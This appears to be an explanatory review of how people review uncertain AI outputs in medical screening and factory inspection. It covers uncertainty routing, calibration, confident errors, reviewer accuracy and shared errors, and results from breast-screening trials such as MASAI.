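# Human review of uncertain AI output in medicine and manufacturing

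## Where people review AI output in hospitals and factories

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must check or decide a case before an AI system's output takes effect. In hospitals, clinicians review output for medical images, alarms, draft notes and treatment advice. In factories, inspectors review output mainly from camera inspection of parts. In many recent designs, the software scores how trustworthy each output is and sends only the doubtful cases to a person.

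*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a breast screening method that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested on past exams. An AI model reads each mammogram and estimates both the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the probability alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. If it is high, two radiologists read the exam, as they would have done without AI. For one 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer, the model gave a malignancy score of 40, too low for a recall, but an uncertainty of 0.86, high enough to send her exam to the radiologists.

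Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, propose much the same approach to inspecting the printing on Philips electric shavers. A detector trained only on good units flags any image that looks abnormal. A second model then classifies the defect (a fingerprint, a smudge, an interrupted print) and computes the uncertainty of that classification. Uncertain cases go to an inspector. A unit that the detector passes as normal never reaches the second model, so no inspector reviews it. The team has tested parts of this system but not yet the whole line.

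### The main uses

Image reading is the most familiar medical use. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms and possible nodules on chest scans. A radiologist then confirms or dismisses these findings, taking the patient's history into account. The paper is a narrative review without pooled results, so it is more useful for learning where hospitals use such systems than how much they help.

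Hospital monitors generate thousands of data points per patient per day, and simple limits on heart rate or blood pressure set off so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them. Predictive models filter and rank the alarms, or warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A nurse or doctor decides what to do, but gets a prompt only when an alarm sounds. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes how clinicians tend to take a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance.

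Large language models now draft notes, summaries and letters for clinicians to check. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* lists fabricated references and inaccurate summaries among the risks, and calls for continuous supervision by physicians. A draft is harder to route for review than an image because it contains many claims. Only one sentence may be wrong, and a reviewer could not locate it from a single uncertainty figure for the whole document.

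Treatment advice covers drug doses, cancer therapies and the order in which an emergency department sees its patients. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a language-model system that keeps the successive versions of its instructions from training and combines the prescriptions they produce. It recommends a prescription when these mostly agree and hands the case over when they vary widely.

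In manufacturing, the largest body of work is on surface defects, such as scratches on steel, dents and bad print. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) pairs the defect label with a visual explanation and a drafted report, on the grounds that quality engineers need to know how reliable a prediction is before it affects production. The phrase "human in the loop" can also refer to controlling a machine rather than reviewing its output. Banerjee, Acton and Chen (2026), in *Admittance-Based Surface Alignment for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Visual Inspection*, use it for an operator who helps steer the inspecting robot over a part.

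Inspection in assembly and electronics checks whether every component is present, in the right place and the right way round. Manufacturers use cameras to find missing components and faulty solder joints on circuit boards, and an operator typically rechecks the boards that the machine rejects.

In the production of injectable medicines, people or machines inspect filled vials and syringes for particles, cracks and poor seals. Discarding a good vial costs money, but a missed glass fragment can be injected into a patient.

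### Four arrangements that share a name

The protection a reviewer gives depends first on which outputs they see. Olawade and colleagues sort systems by how much authority the human keeps, which is a separate matter because a doctor may have full authority over a case she never sees.

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a guide to safe image recognition, recommends that a clinician review every AI output in medical diagnosis. She checks whether the tool is approved for the case, whether two different models agree, and whether their uncertainty is low, and then compares the result with her own judgment. High uncertainty serves as a warning, but she reviews cases with low uncertainty too. An earlier version of the framework required a human decision on every case in every setting, but the 2025 guide relaxes this for factories, where inspection may involve thousands of images a day.

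A person may instead review only the uncertain outputs. In the guide's factory version, an operator receives an image when a model's uncertainty exceeds a set limit or when two models assign different defects to it. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed the same division for mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* and called it "decision referral". If 50 of 1,000 images go to the operator, the other 950 results take effect without human review.

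In independent reading, a person reads every exam without relying on the model's answer, so she may catch the model's mistakes even where its uncertainty is low. Some screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, and *A Narrative Review of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the option of replacing one of them with AI. When the two readings disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further reading that settles it.

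Finally, a person may only monitor the system. In the factory guide, operators check a number of images by hand at regular intervals, and if they find systematic deviations, the model goes back into development. This can reveal that a model has deteriorated, but it will not usually stop an individual bad part. Some medical systems also work without case-by-case review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of software that screened people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist also reading the images.

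Real systems mix these types of review. A factory may send uncertain images to an operator and spot-check the rest, but spot checks give less protection than full review.

### Risk scores and uncertainty

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a disease or defect is. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, for whom the CRASH tool estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. This means that about 59 of 100 such patients would die or become severely disabled in that time. Model uncertainty is a separate measure of how far to trust the estimate for this one patient. CRASH gives it as a 95% interval, here from 47.7% to 69.3%. If the interval ran from 8.1% to 89.1%, the same 59% score would be of doubtful use to a doctor.

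Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Two patients with identical data may fare differently, and even the best possible model could not tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, for instance about a kind of defect absent from its training images. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, recommends further evaluation in ambiguous cases, but treats epistemic uncertainty as a reason for the model to give no prediction. Clinicians seem to have similar preferences. In a survey on AI prescribing, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) found that 15.3% of respondents wanted the system to withhold its advice when the case was ambiguous, and 46.9% when the model lacked knowledge.

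It is tempting to treat a risk score of 50% as a confession of ignorance. Sometimes the two coincide by construction. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, describe the simplest measure of uncertainty, which uses nothing but the score *s* on a scale from 0 to 1:

*u* = 1 − 2 · |*s* − 0.5|

A score of 0.5 gives *u* = 1, the maximum, and a score of 0.9 gives *u* = 0.2. The Dutch mammogram study used entropy computed from the average score of the most suspicious region. Entropy also peaks at a score of 0.5.

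Other methods compute several predictions for the same image and measure their spread. An ensemble uses several separately trained models. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, with random parts of it switched off each time. An invented example with ten predictions per image shows how the two kinds of measure come apart:

| Ten predictions for one image | Average risk | *u*, from the average | Spread (standard deviation) |
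|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| All ten give 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five give 0.10, five give 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Nine give 0.05, one gives 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Ten predictions of 0.50 have the same average as five of 0.10 and five of 0.90, but the predictions in the second set differ widely. The image with an average risk of 14% would look fairly safe on its score alone, although one prediction in ten strongly indicates disease. High spread and middling scores still tend to occur together, because predictions can vary more when their average is near 0.5. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with average *m* cannot exceed *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 and about 0.02 at an average of 0.02.

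Many screening designs route cases by risk, not uncertainty. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated one such design on past Norwegian exams. Scores of 1 to 5 out of 10 counted as negative, and exams with scores of 6 to 10 went to two radiologists. An exam with a score of 10 goes to radiologists because cancer looks likely, whether or not the prediction is uncertain. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish variant with two score limits. No radiologist read exams below the lower limit, and women with scores above the upper limit got extra assessment even after radiologists had found nothing.

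### Calibration, thresholds and deferral

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 100 outputs a probability of 80% each, about 80 of them should prove right. Calibration is measured across groups, so a calibrated model can still be useless for individuals. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses data on ovarian tumours, 37% of which were malignant. A model that gave every patient in that data a 37% risk would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it could not distinguish patients with malignant tumours from those with benign ones.

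In their own experiment, they trained 59,400 models with reasonable variations in method, measurement and source hospital, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 patients in each training set, a patient's estimated risk varied over an average range of 4 percentage points from sampling variation alone, and 39 points when the other variations were included. The usual interval covers only sampling variation, so a narrow interval on a doctor's screen understates how uncertain the estimate is.

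A threshold sets the predicted risk at which a model recommends action. Barreñada and colleagues use 10%, a common threshold in ovarian cancer diagnosis, as the point at which a model would recommend surgery. This treats one missed cancer as equal in harm to nine unnecessary operations, since the odds at 10% are one to nine. Whether uncertainty matters for a patient depends on where the threshold lies. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% supports treatment despite its width, because every value is above the threshold, while a narrower interval from 5% to 30% leaves the decision open. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. The standard calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, which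 favors a biopsy, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 4.7%, which does not.

A system abstains when it withholds an output. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a possible starting point, that a model give no prediction unless its estimate rests on the equivalent of at least 10 patients. A system defers when it passes the decision to a person, as the Dutch design does with an exam whose uncertainty is 0.86. If a system abstains without deferring, the clinician sees no output and works as if the tool were absent. The rule that determines which cases a person sees is called routing. It is usually a limit on uncertainty, though Wundram and Baumgartner also test learned deferral, in which developers add "defer" to the list of answers and train the model to choose it when its answer would probably be wrong.

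Routing by uncertainty misses confident errors, which are wrong outputs that the model marks as certain. The Dutch data include one for a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive cancer. Her exam had a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so no radiologist would have seen it under the hybrid design. In the actual screening round, two radiologists disagreed about her exam, and arbitration led to her recall.

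When a case does reach a person, the review can suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a radiologist, reading alone, judges 80 of 100 difficult exams correctly, but only 60 when the same exams come with wrong advice. The advice has led to 20 more misjudged exams. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because no prompt came. With alarms, the concern is the second kind of error.

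### Why route cases at all

The most obvious reason to have people review only uncertain output is to save labour. Verboom presents uncertainty-based reading as a possible answer to workforce shortages, and Sapoutzoglou and colleagues describe the manual final check as a bottleneck on production lines. If a person had to check everything, much of the saving from automation would be lost.

An experienced inspector may also recognise a new kind of defect that a model would mislabel. Good production lines make few defective parts, so a model has few to learn from, and Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that it may confidently give a familiar label to a defect that was not in its training data. Routing uncertain cases to an inspector helps only if the model's uncertainty score rises for such parts, which may not happen if the model is poorly trained.

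Errors also differ in the harm they do. A false negative is a missed disease or defect, and a false positive is a healthy patient or sound part that the system flags. Take 1,000 women of whom 8 have cancer. A reader who flags 7 of the 8 has a sensitivity of 87.5%, and if she passes 962 of the 992 healthy women, her specificity is about 97%. The 30 healthy women she flags face anxiety and further tests. The cancer she misses may become an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between two screening rounds after a screen was read as normal. In factories, the relative harm of the two errors depends on the part. A missed smudge on a shaver is a nuisance, but a missed flaw in a train's wheel bearing could derail the train. It makes sense to send more cases to a person when a miss would do more harm.

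Responsibility is another reason for human review, apart from any legal duty. Sánchez notes that an identifiable, licensed person answers for a clinician's own judgment, while accountability for algorithmic support is spread across developers, hospitals and users. According to Verboom, women in screening programmes are generally positive about AI, but most still want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

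## The safety argument for sending uncertain cases to a person

The argument for selective review is that a model can handle the cases it gets right while a person handles those it would get wrong. This should be safer than reviewing nothing. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The uncertainty signal picks out most of the model's errors.
2. The cases left to the model are safe enough without review.
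3. The reviewer gets the flagged cases right.
4. The reviewer does not fail on the same cases as the model.
5. The reviewer has the time to look properly and the authority to change the outcome.

A hospital or factory can test each premise separately, but all five must hold. An excellent uncertainty score protects few patients if the doctor reviewing the uncertain cases has ten seconds for each.

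### How much error remains

Let *e* be the model's error rate and *r* the share of all cases that the system routes to a reviewer. Let *s* be the share of the model's errors among those routed cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the routed errors, and spoils a share *h* of the correct routed outputs by changing them. The error rate after review is then

*E* = *e*(1 − *s*) + *es*(1 − *d*) + (*r* − *es*)*h*

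The term *e*(1 − *s*) represents the confident errors, which no reviewer sees. The next term represents the errors the reviewer sees but leaves in place, and the last represents the correct outputs she turns into errors.

In an invented example, a system processes 10,000 cases and gets 500 (5%) wrong. It routes 2,000 cases to a reviewer, including 350 of the 500 errors (*s* = 70%). The reviewer corrects 280 of these errors and leaves 70. She also introduces errors into 33 of the 1,650 correct outputs she sees. The 70 errors she leaves, the 33 she introduces and the 150 in confident outputs she never sees add up to 253, or 2.53% of all cases. The table varies the assumptions, again with invented figures.

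| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors nobody reviewed | Errors reviewed but left | Correct outputs spoiled | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 5.00% | 0% | 0% | 5.00% |
| Random cases, *d* = 80%, *h* = 2% | 20% | 4.00% | 0.20% | 0.38% | 4.58% |
| Uncertain cases, *d* = 80%, *h* = 2% | 20% | 1.50% | 0.70% | 0.33% | 2.53% |
| Uncertain cases, *d* = 50%, *h* = 2% | 20% | 1.50% | 1.75% | 0.33% | 3.58% |
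| Uncertain cases, perfect reviewer | 20% | 1.50% | 0% | 0% | 1.50% |
| Every case, *d* = 60%, *h* = 1% | 100% | 0% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% |

Even a perfect reviewer leaves an error rate of 1.5%, because confident errors are never sent for review. Better training or more time for reviewers cannot lower this rate. That requires a better model, a better uncertainty signal, or a limit that sends more cases to review. Confident errors are also hard to notice afterwards. In this example, one in 53 unreviewed outputs is wrong, so an inspector who spot-checked 50 a day would come across about one error a day.

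The last row is for a person who reviews every case. She is assumed to correct a smaller share of the errors, because errors are rarer among the cases she sees and include those the model marked as certain. She is also assumed to spoil fewer correct outputs, since most cases are easy. The result is slightly worse than selective review with a good reviewer, and it requires five times as much reading. But the comparison is sensitive to *d*. If she corrected 69% of all errors instead of 60%, full review would give the better result.

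The last two terms of the formula add up to the reviewer's own mistakes on routed cases. Routing reduces error only if she makes fewer mistakes on those cases than the model did. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital would do better to calculate it separately for missed disease and for false alarms.

### Picking out the errors

To support the first premise, a developer would run the model on cases with known answers and count how many of its errors fall among the routed ones. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports figures close to the invented ones. The system made 89 errors on 1,218 test prompts, a rate of 7.3%. After it deferred the least confident 20%, 25 errors remained among the other 975 answers, so about 72% of the errors were in the deferred fifth. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors,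 so to catch every error in this test, the system would have had to defer the other 65% of the prompts. Zero errors in 427 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

A confidence signal can pick out the right cases for review without being calibrated. Suppose a model attaches 99% confidence to all its correct answers and 95% to all its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a limit of 97% would send every error to a reviewer. Calibration matters when a hospital sets the limit in advance as a probability. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tested a medical model that gives its answers as generated text. They reconstructed its confidence from the probabilities of that text and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the task. When they trained the same underlying model to assign probabilities to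 a list of possible answers, the gap fell to between 1 and 9 points.

Recalibration cannot fix a confidence score that ranks cases badly. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models (which answer questions about images) whether slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain cancer, no confidence cutoff brought the error rate among the accepted answers down to 5% for any of the models, even though the researchers chose the cutoffs using the correct answers. When a 10% error rate was allowed, the best model could answer 24.4% of the slices and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

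The best model's average confidence was 0.97 when it reported an abnormality and 0.905 when it called a slice normal. Both averages were the same for right and wrong answers, so its confidence hardly depended on whether it was correct. Rescaling the confidence scores would leave the cases in the same order. These were fairly small open models that processed one slice at a time, and the reference labels also counted changes caused by treatment as positive. The experiment tested only the confidence that a model states with its answer, so another measure of uncertainty might do better.

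Whether routing works can depend on the uncertainty measure. Wundram and Baumgartner compared seven deferral methods on 101,442 eye images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. With three of the uncertainty measures, including the simple one based on the score alone, accuracy on the remaining images rose as the system deferred more. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell, which means the system was deferring images it would have classified correctly. One of the learned-deferral systems mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

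With noise added to the images, only two methods still worked as expected. On photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, no model classified well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the value of *s* in a published test will hold for its own equipment. A signal can still be useful if it doesn't catch everything. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the mechanism withheld most, but not all, of the predictions likely to mislead clinicians.

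### Cases left to the model

A model can send most of its errors to a reviewer and still leave too many unreviewed. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of cases and sends 40% of cases to a reviewer, including 90% of its errors. About 3.3% of its unreviewed outputs are wrong. Another model is wrong on only 2% of cases and sends 10% of cases to a reviewer, including 30% of its errors. Its uncertainty signal is much worse at catching errors, but only about 1.6% of its unreviewed outputs are wrong. The evidence for the second premise is therefore the error rate among unreviewed cases and what those errors would do to a patient or a product.

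*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines "risk reduction" as the proportion by which deferral lowers the number of errors accepted without review, which is the same quantity as *s*. An error counts as removed once the case reaches a clinician, whether or not the clinician corrects it.

Leibig and colleagues' simulation using German mammograms gives some direct support for sending uncertain cases to a person. On exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, their AI alone was less accurate than a single radiologist, but it did better on the exams it was confident about. The chance that it scored a random exam with cancer higher than a random normal exam was 98.2% among confident cases and 95.1% overall. When the radiologist read only the doubtful exams and the AI decided the rest, sensitivity rose from the radiologist's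 87.2% to 89.8%, and specificity rose from 93.4% to 94.3%.

However, the data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not count an error when the AI confidently passed an exam with a cancer that both radiologists had missed. The simulation also assumed that nobody would correct a confident result. Vara, which employed several of the researchers, funded the work.

Overall error rates can be misleading when disease is rare. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven retrospective screening studies, puts the proportion of false negatives at between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the score at which the AI flags an exam. But if 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, even a programme that passed every exam without looking would be wrong about only 0.8% of them. A better measure is the share of cancers that falls among the exams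 nobody reads.

Testing on the wrong population can also make a model look safer than it is. One model that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested was wrong on about 4% of slices from healthy volunteers, so on those slices it would have met a 5% error limit without deferring any to a person. But it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

### The reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases

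The third premise depends on how often a radiologist corrects errors among the flagged cases and how often she changes correct outputs to wrong ones. Her average accuracy is weak evidence of either rate, because the flagged exams are not typical. Few studies report both rates, but they can be calculated from an experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own.

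In 1,760 paired readings, the second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false positives, so *d* was 48%. They changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings into wrong ones, so *h* was about 5%. Review lowered the error rate from 25% to 17%. With these values of *d* and *h*, the remaining error in the invented routing example is 4.2%, compared with 5% without review. The values are only a rough guide to selective review, because the second readers saw every exam and the counts combine AI and human first readings. The sample also had a far higher rate of cancer than real screening, with 95 cancers among 220 women.

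The result also depends on the reviewer. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience read exams without AI. The radiologists' sensitivity was 54.8% and their specificity 83.6%. The researchers also tested the reverse of the usual design, with the AI making the final decision when the radiologist was unsure. This would make sense wherever the AI reads difficult images better than the person does.

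Some flagged images do not contain enough information for any reader to settle the case. A reviewer can then improve on the model only if she has other evidence, such as an earlier exam, an ultrasound scan, or the manufactured part itself to measure.

### Errors that the reviewer and the model share

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will not necessarily correct 90% of the model's errors. She may be right about the same easy cases as the model and wrong about the same hard ones. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model would get the same information, and evaluators would score both against a reference standard. Their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases gives this table:

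| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 | 925 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of all cases. If her errors were independent of the model's, she would also be wrong on 9.5% of the model's 75 errors, or about 7, and could correct the other 90.5%. In the table she is wrong on 15 of the 75, so *d* is at most 80% if she relies on her own judgment. If they shared 45 errors, *d* would be at most 40%. The overall accuracy of the clinician and the model would be the same in both cases, so a hospital that looked only at those two figures would not notice the difference.

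The same table also shows that if the clinician's answer always replaced the model's, she would correct 60 errors but introduce 80, raising the error rate from 7.5% to 9.5%. Her review helps only if she can recognise when the model is right and she is wrong.

A model and a clinician can fail on the same cases even if they reason differently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and that each gets 40% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones wrong, independently of the other. Each is wrong on 58 cases, or 5.8%. But both are wrong on about 16, nearly all of them hard, so the clinician fails on 28% of the model's errors. If the system sent exactly the 100 hard cases to the clinician and replaced the model's answers with the clinician's, those cases would contain 40 errors on average both before and after review. Amoei and colleagues point to a precedent in software engineering. In 1986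 Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Mammograms that are hard for radiologists to read are somewhat harder for AI too. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every exam. A panel had reviewed earlier exams and identified cancers that were visible but that both radiologists had missed. The better model detected 83% of these cancers and 90% of the others. Both models also did worse when radiologists disagreed about where a cancer was. The study did not test how well radiologists do on cases the AI gets wrong, which is what selective review depends on.

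Data from breast cancer survivors in Seoul suggest that human reviewers may miss many of the same cases as an AI. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with the original radiologists' readings for 454 women who developed cancer in the other breast. Both found 205 of the cancers, the AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. The radiologists therefore found 76% of the cancers that the AI detected but only 21% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have found about 54% of each group.

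The 21% probably overstates how far the two readers share weaknesses, because some of these 145 cancers did not show on a mammogram and only ultrasound or MRI revealed them. A radiologist's review of those mammograms would still not have found the cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, and the same caution applies to them. The AI gave 8 of those screens a low risk score and marked the right place in only 3, but doctors found half of the cancers on supplemental MRI, so some may not have been visible on a mammogram.

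Shared failures also occur in written diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a language model misdiagnosed 4 of 40 cases. Most intermediate-level physicians and most senior physicians also got those 4 wrong when they worked without the model. Review by the typical physician in either group would have corrected none of the model's errors, though 4 is very few cases and rare diseases are an extreme test.

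Other evidence suggests that people and models often make different errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. According to Amoei and colleagues, a physician's errors differed more from a model's than two models' errors differed from each other. In the Seoul data, 68% of the cancers that only radiologists found were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 41% of those that only the AI found. Radiologists may be better at telling cancer from the effects of surgery. The overlap between human and AI errors therefore has to be measured for each task and group of patients, and for selective review it should be measured on the cases sent to a person.

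Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. To their knowledge, no one has published this table for a language model and unaided clinicians on a hospital's own cases. Even a good result may not last once clinicians work with the model, since automation bias can lead them to accept its errors. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

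### Time and authority

The fifth premise depends on staffing and rules, so a test with volunteers in a quiet room cannot establish it. Better evidence would be the time reviewers spend on each case at normal workload, and records of how often they overrule the model and what happens when they do. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were both associated with self-reported major errors. This is a reason to doubt that a reviewer's accuracy in a short experiment will hold through a long shift, although self-reports cannot show that tiredness caused the errors.

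Workload can also rise without warning. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day and sends 20% of them to inspectors, who have 20 seconds for each. If a change in lighting doubles the share of uncertain images, the same inspectors have only 10 seconds for each. In the glaucoma tests by Wundram and Baumgartner, small changes to the uncertainty limit sometimes made the deferral rate jump, in some cases to 100%. A factory could raise the limit so that fewer cases reach the inspectors, but this would leave more errors unreviewed.

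Authority means that the reviewer's decision takes effect. A radiologist must be able to recall a woman the model would have cleared, and an inspector must be able to reject a part or stop the line. A reviewer who has to justify every disagreement in writing but can accept the model's output with one click has a reason to accept it even when in doubt. Amoei and colleagues propose giving named people the power to pause the tool and sending disagreements between clinician and model to an independent second clinician. Hospitals that adopted AI because they were short of clinicians may not have a second one available.

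## Breast screening in which AI decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. In a programme that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women with two readers, the second reader does half of the reading and accounts for roughly one in eleven of the cancers found. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and nearly all the women whose images they read are healthy.

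The second reading is more independent in some countries than in others. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes blinded reading in the Netherlands, where the second reader does not know what the first decided. In Skåne, Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment. German radiologists read independently, and if either finds an exam suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference.

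Two readers still miss cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in retrospect. AI might therefore find some of these cancers as well as save reading time. Three recent studies tested this by changing double reading. MASAI, a Swedish trial, dropped the second reader for most exams. PRAIM, a German study, kept both readers but gave them labels and warnings from an AI. A Dutch study simulated removing both radiologists wherever the AI was certain.

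### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave exams a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The 0.7% of exams without a score went to standard double reading.

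Radiologists could see the score before reading the exam. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists had instructions to read the image before switching the marks on. A separate flag identified the 1% of exams with the highest risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women with flagged exams unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A radiologist always made the final decision and could take a difficult exam to a consensus meeting.

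The designers hoped to use the bias that a score creates. Lång and colleagues expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman, and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The danger is that a cancer with a score of 3 could go to a single radiologist who already expects a normal exam. The researchers saw no harmful automation bias, because false positives had not increased. But a stable number of false positives cannot show whether low scores led radiologists to miss cancers, and interval cancers are better evidence of that.

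Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report 338 cancers found in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The study did not measure the time saved, which may not be 44% because the exams still read twice are the more suspicious ones.

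An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women showed a 20% increase in cancer detection, which Sánchez notes was not statistically significant. The increase in the full trial was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could turn into over-reliance.

The interim data show how the detected cancers in the AI group were spread across the scores:

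| AI risk score | Exams | Radiologists per exam | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 416 | 208 |

The exams that got a second reader contained 85% of the detected cancers. At scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 exams for each cancer they found. However, the table leaves out cancers that nobody found at screening. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read the exams for more than half of those interval cancers, although some of the cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram.

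The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose exams carried the highest-risk flag, despite the instruction. In the interim data, they recalled 189 of the 490 women with this flag, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added up to 301 false positives to the 617 in the whole AI group. The radiologists' decisions clearly spared many healthy women further tests, but the recall figures cannot show whether some of the women they did not recall had cancer.

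### Interval cancers and the limits of non-inferiority

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which took at least two years of follow-up to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

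MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Given the reading time saved, the researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI method passed. But the trial did not rule out an 18% increase, which would mean about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

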